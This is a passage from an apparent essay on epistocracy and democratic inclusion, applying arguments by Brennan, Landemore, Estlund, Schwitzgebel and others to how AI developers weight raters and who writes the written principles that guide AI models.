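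In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan separates two complaints, that unequal representation is unfair in itself and that it will harm disadvantaged people. He answers that fairness doesn't require equal suffrage, and that for most forms of epistocracy the prediction of harm rests on questionable assumptions. His earlier paper compares a voting exam with the requirement that surgeons have medical degrees. If poverty keeps some people out of medical school, the injustice is the poverty, not the requirement. But unlike people who can't become surgeons, people who lose their vote lose a means of protecting their interests. Brennan admits in the same paper that a governing party could use exams to exclude its opponents.

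### Diverse groups and able ones

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by the epistocrats' own standard, the quality of decisions. Her book *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* argues that a group's intelligence depends more on its members' cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how they think about problems, than on their individual ability.

Much of her case comes from a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a group of problem solvers with varied methods can beat a group of the best individual performers. The best performers often think alike and get stuck at the same point. Suppose a chatbot's draft contains ten faults. The three best reviewers each find the same seven. Three weaker reviewers find only four each, but their lists barely overlap, so together they can find all ten.

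The weaker reviewers succeed only if everyone recognises a fault once somebody points it out. Hong and Page's model likewise assumes that all the problem solvers agree on which solutions are better. That assumption is reasonable for errors in computer code but not for a joke about religion, where people disagree about whether there is a fault.

Critics doubt that the model supports Landemore's argument, even when people share a standard. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) notes that she relies heavily on Hong and Page's studies. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) attacks both the theorem and her use of it. The panel of five raters is also a counterexample to any general claim that including more people improves accuracy, since its best member alone was more accurate than a head count.

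The case for having varied raters is stronger when they search for problems than when they vote. A developer could ask a wide range of people to look for possible harms, then use clinicians' records to weight estimates of how often those harms occur. Someone can help by spotting an overlooked side effect even if they have little weight in the final estimate.

### Can anyone recognise a moral expert?

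So far, the strongest cases for unequal weights have involved factual questions. To justify unequal weights on moral questions, a developer would need to know that some people have better moral judgement and be able to identify those people.

The first claim is fairly easy to accept. Estlund argues that anyone who thinks discrimination can really be unjust already accepts that some people are mistaken about it and others less so. That doesn't show that people with better moral judgement share any trait that a test could measure.

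In a study published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and replying to students' emails, and checked some answers against records of behaviour. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy who had. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

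Conduct is an imperfect measure of judgement, since a doctor who smokes can still know that smoking is dangerous. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested judgement more directly by giving people moral dilemmas in different orders. A considered verdict about whether someone may sacrifice one person to save five shouldn't depend on which version of the dilemma came first. In their 2012 study, the order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it did other people, and it also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, neither a pause for reflection nor self-reported expertise on the issue reduced these effects.

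The experiments count against using a philosophy degree as a quality weight, because people with the degree were still prone to a kind of instability that nearly everyone would call a mistake. But the experiments don't prove that philosophers have no better moral judgement than anyone else. Philosophers may be better at noticing contradictions or explaining the arguments on each side, which the studies didn't measure.

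### Informing people before counting them

A developer could try to inform everyone and then count them equally, instead of giving informed people more weight. One way is to choose citizens at random and have them hear and discuss evidence before they decide. Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, argues for choosing representatives at random because she thinks more inclusive assemblies make better decisions. Claudio López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, which Brennan ranked second among his eight systems, also selects people at random, but they may vote only after they complete exercises to build their competence.

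Random selection gives everyone the same chance of taking part, but not the same influence over the discussion. Whoever chooses the expert witnesses and writes the briefing papers can steer the result, and confident speakers may dominate. Small panels can also leave groups out. If 10% of the population belongs to a minority, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including no one from that minority.

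An easier method is to estimate what people would want if they were informed. The political scientist Scott Althaus compared the opinions of better- and worse-informed Americans with similar backgrounds, and used the differences to predict the views of a fully informed public with the same demographics. According to Brennan, Althaus found that this simulated public had systematically different preferences from the real one.

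Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of a population, and a developer wants to know whether people want a chatbot to give fuller medical answers. Half of the larger group is well informed, but only a tenth of the smaller group is.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among uninformed people | 30% | 40% | – |
| Support among informed people | 50% | 80% | – |
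| Head count | 40% | 44% | 41.6% |
| Counting only informed people | 50% | 80% | 53.5% |
| Estimated support if everyone were informed | 50% | 80% | 62% |

The estimate keeps each group's share of the population, so it avoids the most obvious form of the demographic objection, but it still makes individuals' influence very unequal. The informed members of the smaller group are 4% of the population but stand in for 40%, so each counts as ten people. Each informed member of the larger group counts as two, and the uninformed count only towards their group's size. If the few informed members of the smaller group differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with knowledge, the estimate will be wrong. Ingham and Wiens describe this selection bias.

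The researcher also has to decide what counts as being informed. A quiz about drug chemistry and one about the cost of treatment could pick out different people and produce different estimates.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea much further in 2004 with a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. Under it, a powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal starts from humanity as a whole rather than a selected group of wise people.

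Extrapolation can reintroduce unequal influence, because somebody has to specify what growing wiser means and in what order the simulated people would learn things. If moral judgements depend on order, as they did for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, two reasonable procedures could lead the same person to support opposite policies. People would also struggle to challenge the result, because their present disagreement could just mean that they were not yet wise enough. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss then applies to whoever designed the extrapolation.

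### Who writes the rules for AI models?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel took a position close to Estlund's in a 2020 article on AI and values. He argued that the main task for alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than identify the one true moral theory. This shifts attention from raters to the people who choose the principles.

Developers increasingly write those principles down. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles. Coyne points out that designers can put more of their own preferences into specific principles than into a vague instruction to avoid harm. The model also has to interpret the principles, using what it learned from a vast amount of human writing. Even if every rater has an equal vote, the people who write the principles can have far more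 influence than any rater.

Company employees do most of this writing. OpenAI's staff maintain its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which its staff mainly wrote after asking outside experts for comments.

Developers have also asked the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for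 its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, then adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

These exercises changed some rules, but in both cases the company decided which results would affect its products. In the 2023 project, the researchers also merged similar suggestions and rewrote them as instructions for a model. The public was only giving advice by Coyne's standard for authority, which requires the developer to accept the result as binding.

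Coyne also warns that when designers defer to raters as experts or as representatives, some of the responsibility for the model's behaviour moves to the raters, whereas the designers remain responsible if raters only apply the designers' judgement. A company that advertises public input but keeps control of the result could therefore appear to share the blame for a harmful answer. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work on technology.

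He doesn't think every decision calls for more public authority. He says that keeping control with the developer makes it clear whom to hold accountable, but also puts decisions in the hands of an arbitrary few and risks paternalism. For high-impact decisions that call for democratic authority, he thinks developers should give raters real power to decide.
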